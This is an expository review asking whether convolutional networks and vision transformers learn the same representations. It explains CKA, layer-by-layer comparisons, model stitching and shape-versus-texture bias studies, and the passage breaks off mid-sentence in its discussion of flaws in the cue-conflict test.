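# Do convolutional networks and vision transformers learn the same representations?

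## Convolution, self-attention and how two networks are compared

A neural network for images turns pixels into lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last list for a task such as naming the object in a photograph. The numbers that a layer produces for a given set of images are that layer's representation. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network does its task well. Many different settings of the weights would work, yet networks trained separately often end up with similar representations. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) were able to match the hidden layers of networks trained from different random weights.

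This similarity may not hold between networks of different designs. Through the 2010s the dominant image model was the convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in 2020, cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to mix information between them. Both kinds do well on the same tasks. If they do so using the same representations, then the data and task largely determine what a network learns, and a finding about the internals of one kind has a fair chance of holding for the other. Otherwise, researchers have to check each such finding in both kinds of network.

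### How each layer moves information across an image

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, usually three positions by three, over its input. At each stop it multiplies the nine values under the filter by nine weights, adds them up and writes the sum to the same position in its output. With X for the input, W for the weights and δ for an offset from the current position p:

Conv(X) at p = sum over the nine offsets δ of X(p + δ) · W(δ)

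With many channels per position, each W(δ) is a matrix. The weights depend on the offset but not on p, so if an object moves a little to the left, the pattern of activations moves left with it, a property called translation equivariance. The sum also includes only immediate neighbours, so the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect one output value, is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 2L + 1 after L layers. Spanning a 224-pixel image this way would take about 112 layers, so CNNs also shrink the grid as they go, which makes each later step cover more of the image.

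The standard CNN in this literature is ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* because adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate. On ImageNet-1K, the usual training set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). It also did worse on its own training images, which rules out overfitting. ResNet adds skip connections, so that a block of layers computes F(x) and outputs F(x) + x. The block can then pass its input through unchanged by setting F(x) to zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

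Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the ViT by changing the transformer, a design from language processing, as little as possible. A 224-pixel-square image becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a learned position embedding, a second vector that marks where the patch sat. It needs one, because self-attention by itself has no notion of order. In each layer, every patch then produces three vectors from its current state: a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of patch i's query with patch j's key, scales it, and converts patch i's scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function). Call the result A(i, j). The new content for patch i is

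Attention at i = sum over all patches j of A(i, j) · value(j)

Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own weights. ViT-Base has twelve heads in each layer. A small two-layer network then processes each patch separately, and skip connections add the input of each of these two steps to its output. The model also processes an extra vector, the class token, along with the patches and uses its final state to represent the whole image.

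Convolution and self-attention both compute weighted sums over positions. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) describes both in one framework, in which a layer computes similarities, selects neighbours and aggregates them. A trained convolution has a fixed weight for each offset, while attention computes new weights for every image from the contents of its patches. Attention also lets a patch in one corner draw on the opposite corner in the first layer. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of positions. An image split into 196 patches has about 38,000 pairs, while its 50,176 pixels would make 2.5 billion, which is why attention is applied to patches instead of pixels.

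### What each architecture builds in

An inductive bias is whatever an architecture or training method favours independently of the data. A CNN has a strong one because every layer treats nearby pixels as belonging together and treats every location alike. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the ViT has very little of this bias. It cuts the image into patches, but its position embeddings start out with no information about the two-dimensional grid, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. It does learn this, and after training, patches in the same row or column have similar position embeddings.

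ViTs have to learn the spatial structure that is built into convolution, which puts them at a disadvantage when data are scarce. Trained on ImageNet-1K without strong regularisation, the first ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on subsets of JFT-300M, an in-house Google collection of 303 million images in 18,000 categories. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more.

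Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer with K² heads can reproduce any convolution with a K × K filter, provided it uses relative position encoding, in which the attention score can depend on the offset between two positions. In their construction, the score doesn't depend on content. Each head has one target offset Δ, and its score at offset δ is −α‖δ − Δ‖² plus a constant. As α grows, the softmax weight on the position at offset Δ approaches 1, so each head selects one neighbour. A learned matrix multiplies that neighbour by the filter weight for its offset, and the sum over heads, nine of them for a 3 × 3 filter, is the convolution.

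That proof treats single pixels as the input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, extended it to patches, where nine heads are enough for any filter less than twice as wide as a patch, and eight are too few. They conclude that ViTs struggle with small datasets because they generalise poorly, not because they lack expressive power. The construction fails if the network has only absolute position embeddings, as the original ViT does, and it needs wider heads than a ViT normally uses. The theorem therefore applies to a close variant of the standard model, and it concerns what a layer could compute, which is little evidence of what the layer will learn in training.

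Cordonnier and colleagues offer some evidence on the second point. They trained a six-layer attention-only network with nine heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. In the early layers, the heads learned to attend to a tight grid around each pixel, much like a convolutional filter. The network matched a small ResNet at 93.8% accuracy, but its attention depended only on position, which already made it partly like a convolution. When attention also depended on content, accuracy dropped to 87.1%, which they thought was probably because the larger model was harder to train.

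The architectures therefore differ more in their built-in assumptions than in what they can express, and engineers can give a transformer some of the bias of a convolutional network. *ConViT* (2021) initializes some attention layers as convolutions but lets training change them, which makes the inductive bias "soft". Li and colleagues first train a convolutional version of the network and then copy its weights into a ViT, which helps considerably when training data are scarce.

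Convolutional networks have also borrowed from transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modified a ResNet-50 one design feature at a time to make it more like the Swin Transformer, a ViT variant that restricts attention to local windows. They cut the input into patches, separated the mixing of positions from the mixing of channels, enlarged the filters to 7 × 7 and removed some of the activation and normalisation layers. By that point ImageNet accuracy had risen from 78.8% to 81.4% without any attention, slightly above the Swin model that needs a similar amount of computation. A few smaller changes followed. Filters wider than 7 × 7 gave no further improvement. The resulting family of networks, ConvNeXt, helps separate the effects of convolution on representations from those of ResNet's other design choices.

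### The convergence claim and its rival

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known account of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, across different architectures, objectives, datasets and kinds of input, such as images and text. If one representation is best for a task, two small networks with different architectures may both be unable to reach it and learn different approximations instead. Larger networks, "even of different architectures", are more likely to be able to reach it because they can express more functions. Two further pressures would also push networks to converge. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, and deep networks lean towards simple solutions, especially as they grow larger.

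The proofs about attention and convolution support the first step, since they show that both designs can express much the same functions. The later steps are shakier. Training may not find a function just because the network can express it, and a function that is simple for one design may not be simple for the other. A 3 × 3 filter is natural for a CNN, but an attention layer needs nine heads, each fixed on a different offset, to reproduce one. A preference for simplicity could therefore lead the two designs to different solutions.

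This leaves two rival predictions: either architecture stops mattering once models are large enough and have enough data, or the two architectures keep learning different representations at any scale. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, asked a similar question about early ViTs, whether they relearn the biases of convolution from scratch or develop new representations, and found striking differences in the hidden layers. The model in Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, allows a middle position. It treats a representation as a common signal (which attributes an object has), plus a bias from architecture and training and some noise from limited data. Part of the bias seems superficial, since subtracting each model's average representation and normalising the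 rest consistently made the models' representations more similar.

To choose between these predictions, we need to separate four possible causes of similarity: architecture, training objective, data and scale. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which did better across a range of tasks had more similar representations. But the models differed in architecture, objective and dataset, so the result doesn't show how much architecture contributed. Most comparisons of downloaded models have this problem. For example, a study might compare a ResNet-50 trained to name objects in ImageNet-1K with a large ViT trained to match hundreds of millions of images to captions. Any of the four causes could explain a difference between their representations. If the representations are similar, a shared cause may be hiding a real effect of architecture.

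An old ResNet and a new ViT from a public repository usually also differ in their training recipe, which includes augmentation, regularisation and schedule. Before Liu and colleagues changed the design of their ResNet-50, they retrained it with a recipe made for transformers, and its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. That 2.7-point gain is about as large as the 2.6 points from the design changes that then took the network past the Swin model.

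### Centred kernel alignment

There is no point in comparing two layers neuron by neuron, since neuron 12 in one network has no particular counterpart in the other, and the layers may differ in width. The usual tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It compares how the two layers arrange the same images relative to one another. Let X be a table of activations with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, every column shifted to average zero, and let Y be the same for the other layer. In its linear form,

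CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals what one gets by listing the dot product of every pair of images in each network, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. It is large when the same pairs of images lie close together in both. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The score stays the same if one rotates either representation, reorders its neurons or multiplies all its activations by a constant, but it changes if one stretches a single direction. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because an index that ignored every invertible linear transformation would be useless for wide layers. It would give the same score to all full-rank layers with at least as many neurons as there are images. They also saw that the strongest directions tend to agree between networks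 trained from different starting points, so a direction's strength carries information.

Four images can illustrate the effect of this choice: an animal indoors, an animal outdoors, a vehicle indoors and a vehicle outdoors. The feature a = (1, 1, −1, −1) separates animals from vehicles, and b = (1, −1, 1, −1) separates indoor from outdoor images.

| First network holds | Second network holds | CKA |
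|---|---|---|
| a | b | 0 |
| a | a and b | 0.71 |
| a | a and 3b | 0.11 |
| b | a and 3b | 0.99 |

In the second row, YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, so the numerator is 16. ‖XᵀX‖ is 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ is √32, about 5.66, so the score is 16 / (4 × 5.66), or 0.71. Tripling the strength of b leaves the numerator at 16 but raises ‖YᵀY‖ to about 36.2, which lowers the score to 0.11. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen layer, would still separate animals from vehicles without error in the second network. In the last row, the score is nearly perfect even though the first network doesn't encode the object at all. CKA measures shared geometry rather than shared information, so a CNN and a ViT can encode the same information and still get a low score.

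Chance can also raise a CKA score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that ordinary CKA gives unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the ratio of neurons to images. With 1,000 random features in each representation and 1,000 images, the formula gives about 0.5. Reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score further, especially for deeper networks, which have more pairs. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images in one network many times, recompute the score each time, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. After this correction, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappears, while agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remains. However, they compared vision models with language models, never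 a CNN with a ViT. Raghu and colleagues compared ViT and ResNet using an approximately unbiased estimator of CKA. This guards against the effect of width, but a single strong direction can still dominate the score.

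## Layer-by-layer comparison and model stitching

Raghu and colleagues compared two ResNets with four ViTs, layer by layer. The ResNets were a ResNet-50 and a 152-layer version with twice the usual number of channels. The ViTs ranged from Base to Huge, with patches 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. In most of the experiments, every network was trained to classify images from JFT-300M, so the dataset and objective can't explain differences between the networks, though size and training recipe could.

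They first computed CKA between every pair of layers within each network, using about 10,000 images and counting normalisation steps and intermediate activations as layers. In the ResNets, the lower layers resemble one another and so do the higher ones, but the two groups are much less similar to each other. In the ViTs, nearly all pairs of layers are highly similar, even when one layer is near the input and the other is near the output.

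Similar layers sit at different relative depths in the two networks. The lower half of the ResNet, about 60 layers by this count, resembles roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT. The upper half resembles about the next third of the ViT, and the ViT's last third has low similarity to every ResNet layer. Raghu and colleagues think this last third differs because it works mainly on the class token, which a ResNet doesn't have. They found an exception when they compared ResNet-50 with the smallest ViT: the upper layers of the two networks were most similar to each other.

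The maps show something closer to convergence in early layers and divergence in later ones. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this study as finding the reverse.

### Attention, skip connections and the class token

Raghu and colleagues tested several causes. One is how far each attention head reaches. In terms of the attention weights A(i, j), a head's attention distance is

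distance = average over images and patches i of [ sum over j of A(i, j) · (pixels between i and j) ]

In the lowest ViT layers, some heads attend to nearby patches and others attend to the whole image, whereas each unit in an early convolutional layer depends only on a small region. In the highest ViT layers, all heads attend globally.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* tests whether attention distance affects the representation by taking subsets of heads from the first block, ordered from most local to most global, and comparing each subset's output with the early ResNet layers. CKA fell steadily as attention distance rose. This is fairly direct evidence that a convolution's small receptive field shapes early features, since the heads all come from one network and were trained on the same data with the same objective.

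Skip connections are a second cause, even though both designs have them. A block outputs F(x) + x, and the ratio ‖x‖ / ‖F(x)‖ compares the input that the skip connection passes through with what the block adds. This ratio is much higher in the ViT than in ResNet-50. In the first half of the ViT, the class token passes through almost unchanged while the blocks rewrite the patches, and in the second half the reverse happens. When ViTs were trained without skip connections in a single middle block, the uniform similarity map split in two, with little resemblance between the layers before and after that block, and accuracy fell by 4%.

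Some of the difference comes from the readout, the step that turns the last layer into an answer. A ResNet averages over all positions before classifying, whereas a standard ViT uses the class token. In the ViT's final layer, the representation of an interior patch is most similar to the input patch at the same location, while a position in the ResNet's final layer is similar to a broad area of the input. But when Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with average pooling instead of a class token, its patch representations were much less localised. Consistent with this, linear probes on a single position in the higher layers classified the image fairly well in ResNet-50 and the pooled ViT, but not in the standard ViT. Either architecture can use average pooling, so this part of the difference has little to do with convolution or attention.

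*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* also includes a preliminary comparison with MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into patches but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention. The map of similarity between its layers has a block structure, but the paper describes MLP-Mixer as closer overall to a ViT than to a ResNet. This suggests that patches and early global mixing may matter more than attention itself.

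### How data changes the early layers

The two largest ViT designs in the study, Large and Huge, did not learn to attend locally in their lowest layers when trained only on ImageNet-1K, and they were much less accurate. After training on JFT-300M, the same designs had local heads. A large ViT with enough data therefore learns part of what a CNN has built in. This supports the convergence view only partly, because the well-trained ViTs also keep global heads, whose output looks least like a ResNet's.

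How much training data a ViT needs depends on the model and the layer. The small ViT with 32-pixel patches learned local attention from ImageNet-1K alone, and gained little accuracy from the larger JFT-300M dataset. ViTs trained on 3% of JFT-300M, about 9 million images, already had lower layers very similar to those of a ViT trained on the full dataset. The higher layers needed far more data, especially in the larger model.

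Zhu, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets*, repeated the cross-network comparison at a small scale, with a ResNet-18 and a ViT of similar size trained from scratch on 32-pixel images. The ViT reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 93% for the ResNet, and 54% against 71% on the harder CIFAR-100. The match that Raghu and colleagues had found was absent on both datasets. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, both networks scored about 95% and much of the match was present. The match therefore appeared only where the ViT had learned the task about as well as the CNN. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one small ViT and three datasets.

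### How far to trust the CKA maps

Raghu and colleagues do not report a comparison between two networks of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. The closest they come is comparing one ViT design trained on different amounts of data. Without a same-architecture baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between a ResNet and a ViT exceeds the ordinary variation between training runs.

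Balogh and Jelasity (2024) offer a partial substitute in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 and ten of a tiny ViT on CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights, and checked whether each layer's best CKA match in another copy was the corresponding layer. It was 96% of the time for the ResNets but only 35% for the ViTs, where guessing among twelve blocks would give about 8%. A likely reason is the uniformity that Raghu and colleagues saw, because when neighbouring layers are nearly alike, the best match among them is partly luck. If large ViTs behave the same way, "the lowest quarter" and "the next third" describe broad regions rather than a layer-to-layer correspondence.

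Another criticism of CKA is that a few images can dominate the score. If their activations move far in one direction, CKA mostly measures whether the other network also separates those images from the rest. This shift need not change the network's outputs, because later layers may ignore that direction. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarises work by Davari and colleagues, who showed that targeted shifts of this kind can change the score arbitrarily without changing the network's behaviour.

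The ViT's uniform map could reflect a few strong directions that pass through every skip connection and keep CKA high from bottom to top, even if the rest of the representation changes considerably. The experiment with missing skip connections doesn't rule this out, because it shows what produces the uniform map but still relies on CKA. The attention distances, skip-connection ratios and linear probes don't use CKA, so the differences they show between the architectures don't depend on its reliability. The lopsided match between ResNet and ViT layers is supported only by CKA.

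### A measure based on nearest neighbours

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, traced the layers with a different measure, called information imbalance. For each of N images, it finds the nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up how that neighbour ranks by distance in layer B:

Δ(A → B) = (2 / N) · average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

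If the two layers agree on every nearest neighbour, all the ranks are 1 and the result is close to 0. If the layers are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the result is about 1. Using ranks limits the influence of a few distant images. The measure is also asymmetric, so it can show whether A predicts B better than B predicts A.

The main comparison covers four large models. A ViT and a ConvNeXt learned to classify ImageNet images, while two other transformers, DINOv2 and iGPT, learned without labels and by predicting the next pixel, respectively. The representation changes gradually from layer to layer in the transformers but irregularly in ConvNeXt. For example, the imbalance relative to ConvNeXt's own middle layer is about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. The standard deviation of such layer-to-layer changes is at least 0.1 in ConvNeXt and under 0.05 in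 the other models. Linear probes showed similar irregularity. In an extreme case, the accuracy of a probe for one ImageNet class jumped between 50% and 100% across neighbouring ConvNeXt layers. Different classes were also easiest to identify at different depths.

Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the locality of convolution may cause the irregularity. But in their appendix, two ConvNeXts trained with self-supervised objectives were markedly smoother than the classifier, so the training method accounts for some of it. Both were still rougher than the ViTs.

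Between models, early layers were most similar to early layers, middle to middle and late to late, except in iGPT, which is a transformer. In the late layers, ConvNeXt was about as close to DINOv2 as the ViT was. The imbalance was around 0.5 in both directions for ConvNeXt, and 0.6 in one direction and 0.4 or less in the other for the ViT. This suggests that a CNN and a transformer go through broadly similar stages in the same order, which is compatible with the lopsided CKA match if the ViT gets through the early stages in fewer layers. However, ConvNeXt's designers modelled it on a transformer, so it is likely to resemble a ViT more than other CNNs do.

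### How model stitching works

A similarity score doesn't show whether one network could make use of another's representation. Model stitching tests this directly. One takes two trained networks, A and B, keeps the early layers of A and the late layers of B, and freezes both. A small trainable layer T goes between them, so that the stitched network computes

output = B_late( T( A_early(image) ) )

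After training only T, researchers compare the stitched network's accuracy with B's. The drop in accuracy is the stitching penalty. T has to be weak, or it could learn the task by itself. It is usually a single linear map applied identically at every position, which in a CNN is a 1 × 1 convolution.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 and found that some early layers of a CNN trained to recognise places could feed the later layers of AlexNet, an older CNN. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) applied it much more widely in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They could join two networks of the same architecture, trained from different seeds, at any layer with at most about 3% extra error, and this held for ViTs as well as CNNs. The early layers of a ResNet-50 trained without labels could replace those of one trained with labels, with up to 5% extra error.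 As a control, they used an untrained network as the source. This added much more error, particularly at deeper layers, so T alone could not explain the low error when both networks were trained.

Stitching and CKA can give conflicting results. Between two ResNet-18s, one trained with labels and one without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. A low CKA score between a CNN and a ViT therefore doesn't mean a stitch between them would fail.

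### Results that join a CNN to a transformer

There is little direct evidence from stitching CNNs to vision transformers. Bansal and colleagues did not try it and warned that stitching across architectures "can be tricky". Part of the difficulty is that the two networks' activations have different shapes. A ResNet shrinks its grid in stages, from 56 positions across to 7, while a ViT with 16-pixel patches keeps a grid 14 positions across throughout and carries a class token that has no counterpart in the ResNet. The Swin Transformer shrinks its grid much as a ResNet does, which makes it easier to stitch to a CNN, and most published CNN-to-transformer stitches use it.

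In *Deep Model Reassembly*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) joined the first two stages of a ResNet-50 to the last two stages of a small Swin model, both pre-trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned the hybrid on CIFAR-100. It reached 85.8% accuracy, against 84.7% for the ResNet and 85.6% for the Swin model. This is weak evidence about the original representations, because fine-tuning can repair a mismatch between them. Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning can even hide the difference between a trained source network and a random one.

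The other result, from Yang and colleagues, is better evidence. They built a large hybrid of CNN and Swin blocks, froze the blocks, and trained only the connecting layers and the final classifier, 1.27 million of about 81 million parameters. The hybrid worked, scoring 78.6% on ImageNet, but a complete Swin model of similar size scored 83.1%. An automated search had picked the blocks from a pool of 30 pre-trained models, partly for their similarity, so the result shows how well a favourable combination can perform rather than how much accuracy is typically lost.

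Engineers have built similar hybrids to balance accuracy against the amount of computation. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023) joins ResNet-18 to a small Swin model with 30 epochs of training, and *ReStNet* (2025) does so on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using CKA to choose where to cut. Neither was designed to measure how similar the original networks were.

Work from 2026 has not filled the gap. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Each had a frozen image encoder followed by a transformer predictor. They stitched the predictors built on three ViT encoders but left out the one built on a ResNet-18, because its output did not fit the patch format. That predictor also stayed the least similar to the others throughout training. Convolution is only one possible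 reason, because the ResNet-18 encoder also differed in size and objective, and the model built on it succeeded at pushing an object into place 26% of the time, against 90% for the best ViT-based model.

A poor stitching result between a CNN and a ViT could reflect how the connecting layer was trained rather than a real incompatibility. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that naive stitching fails even among models such as CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which are typically all transformers. The stitches worked once the connecting layer had first been trained to reproduce the target model's final features.

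### Why a successful stitch can mislead

Successful stitching is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends largely on what T is trained to do. Csiszárik and colleagues distinguished two methods in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). Direct matching fits T so that its output is as close as possible to the activations B would have produced. Task-loss matching trains T so that the stitched network gets the right answers, regardless of the activations in between.

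As a very easy test of task-loss matching, Balogh and Jelasity stitched layers of a network to other layers of the same network and checked whether each layer came out as most similar to itself. It always did with direct matching or CKA, but with task-loss matching it did so only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in the tiny ViT. The trained connecting layer tended to produce activations that were unlike the receiving layers' usual inputs but still led to the correct label. High accuracy after task-loss matching is therefore weak evidence that two representations are alike. Balogh and Jelasity still think the method can show a *lack* of similarity, though the 2026 results on naive stitching are a reason for some caution there too.

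Networks can also stitch well while relying on different information. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) present their own version of a demonstration of this by Smith and colleagues. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class. The network learned little else and scored barely above chance on ordinary images. Yet its deeper layers stitched successfully into a normal CIFAR-10 network when the test images contained the pixel, because the normal network's late layers only needed class information, whether it came from the pixel or the object.

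They propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the real image. They then train T on these synthetic images, with the second network's response to them as the target. If both networks are insensitive to the same differences between images, the second will also represent the synthetic image much like the real one, and T can learn a useful mapping. If the networks rely on different cues, the second network's response to the synthetic image will be unrelated to its response to the real one, and the stitching fails. Under this test, the similarity between the pixel-reading network and the normal one dropped to chance, while two normal networks trained from different seeds retained much more of their similarity.

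The main experiments pair ResNet-18s with each other, and the researchers repeated them with ViTs. The same kind of test between a CNN and a ViT would be more informative than any of the hybrids above. The frozen CNN–Swin network learned its connecting layers from the classification task. Its 78.6% result shows that transformer blocks can get much of the class information they need from convolutional features, but it does not show whether the two architectures use information from the same parts of the image.

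## Shape and texture: which image cues each architecture uses

Researchers find out which parts of an image a network uses by altering images and recording how its answers change. Most of these studies test whether a network recognises an object by its shape or by its texture, such as fur or a repeated surface pattern. The architectures might differ because a convolutional network's small filters can detect texture within a small region, whereas an outline spans much of the image, and a ViT can combine distant patches as early as its first layer.

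### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each of the 1,280 images for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers showed the same images to four CNNs and mapped their ImageNet answers to the same categories.

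The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three CNNs ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, so shape bias varies a good deal even among CNNs.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which they repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the category, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on the training data.

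A network doesn't need to rely much on shape to do well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers tested BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 in which each unit receives input from a square at most 9 pixels wide. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

### Replacing convolution with local attention

The most controlled test of convolution itself comes from Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They compared a ResNet-50 with a version that has local attention in place of its convolutions, and trained both with the same settings. On the cue-conflict images, the ordinary ResNet-50 gave the shape answer 14.4% of the time and the texture answer 47.7% of the time:

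shape bias with convolution = 14.4 / (14.4 + 47.7) = 23.2%

The attention version gave 12.8% shape answers and 50.7% texture answers:

shape bias with local attention = 12.8 / (12.8 + 50.7) = 20.2%

So attention did not make the network rely more on shape. However, each attention layer covered only a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. The experiment therefore tests the effect of computing weights from the image's content, but not the effect of global attention, which ViTs have from their early layers.

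Changes to the training images had a much larger effect. Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes keeping as little as 8% of it, which can cut off most of an object's outline. Hermann and colleagues kept at least 64% of each image and added colour distortion, blur and noise. When they also strengthened the augmentation and trained for longer, a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so texture is a useful cue for ordinary photographs.

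Shape bias describes a network's answers, which may not reflect everything in its representation. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer to identify either the shape or the texture category of the cue-conflict images. The probes were right 66.2% of the time for shape and 80.9% for texture, compared with about 6% by guessing. Shape accuracy dropped after the network averaged its features over all positions. A CNN can therefore answer by texture while its hidden layers still carry much of the information about shape, and the representations of two networks may differ less than their shape biases suggest.

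### Shape bias in vision transformers

Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, found that four ViTs had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50. All five models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on ImageNet-1K. The shared datasets make this better evidence than most comparisons of downloaded models, but even the smallest ViT had more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet, and the training recipes differed. Fine-tuning the smallest ViT and the ResNet on augmented images raised shape bias in both.

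In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including the cue-conflict set. The five ViTs had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs, but a group of adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored higher than nearly all the other models. Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network, and the stronger this training was, the higher the shape bias. So convolutional networks can have a higher shape bias than an ordinary ResNet does.

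Geirhos and colleagues describe the effects of architecture and data on accuracy as additive, since ViTs trained on about a million images were already more accurate on the altered images than standard CNNs, and more training data helped further. But their regression found a clear effect of dataset size and an interaction between size and architecture, with no significant main effect of using a transformer. This may be because the CNN nearly matched the ViT when both had more data. A standard ResNet-50 scored 55.9% and one pre-trained on 14 million images scored 65.4%, while the same increase in data raised ViT-Base only from 65.8% to 66.9%. The ResNet's training recipe also changed, however, so the extra data may not explain all of its gain.

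### Whether the architectures make the same mistakes

Two networks can have the same accuracy and shape bias but fail on different images. Error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa, measures whether they succeed and fail on the same ones more often than chance would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both networks are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 95% of the images. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the images. If half of each network's errors fell on the same images, they would agree on 95%, and κ would be 0.045 / 0.095, or 0.47.

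Geirhos and colleagues found that most models made highly consistent errors on sketches, regardless of architecture or training objective. In an appendix, they compared a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks, including VGG-16, an older CNN without skip connections, and ViT-S, a small ViT trained on ImageNet.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised images | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
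|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The ResNet agrees less with the ViT than with another CNN on every set, most noticeably on edges, so architecture makes some difference. Changing the training images has a larger effect. A ResNet-50's errors resemble those of a ViT trained on the same photographs much more than those of another ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, except on silhouettes, where the scores are almost equal.

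Geirhos and colleagues suggest that every sufficiently flexible network can use the same shortcuts in a dataset. BagNet-9 fits this explanation, since its tiny receptive field rules out many of the strategies available to the ResNet and the ViT. On the cue-conflict set, however, BagNet-9 agrees with the ResNet almost as much as the ViT does. The table also includes only one ViT and no comparison between two ResNet-50s trained from different seeds.

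Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answer a network gives. Tuli and colleagues found that the ViTs were closer to people than the ResNet was in which images they misclassified, but the ResNet was closer in which categories it mistook for which others. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't make a network more human-like in every respect.

### Faults in the cue-conflict test

Later studies have questioned whether the cue-conflict images measure a preference for texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. The texture can also contain pieces of shape. For example, the source image for "bottle" shows many bottles side by side. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes,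 which may have nudged them towards shape.

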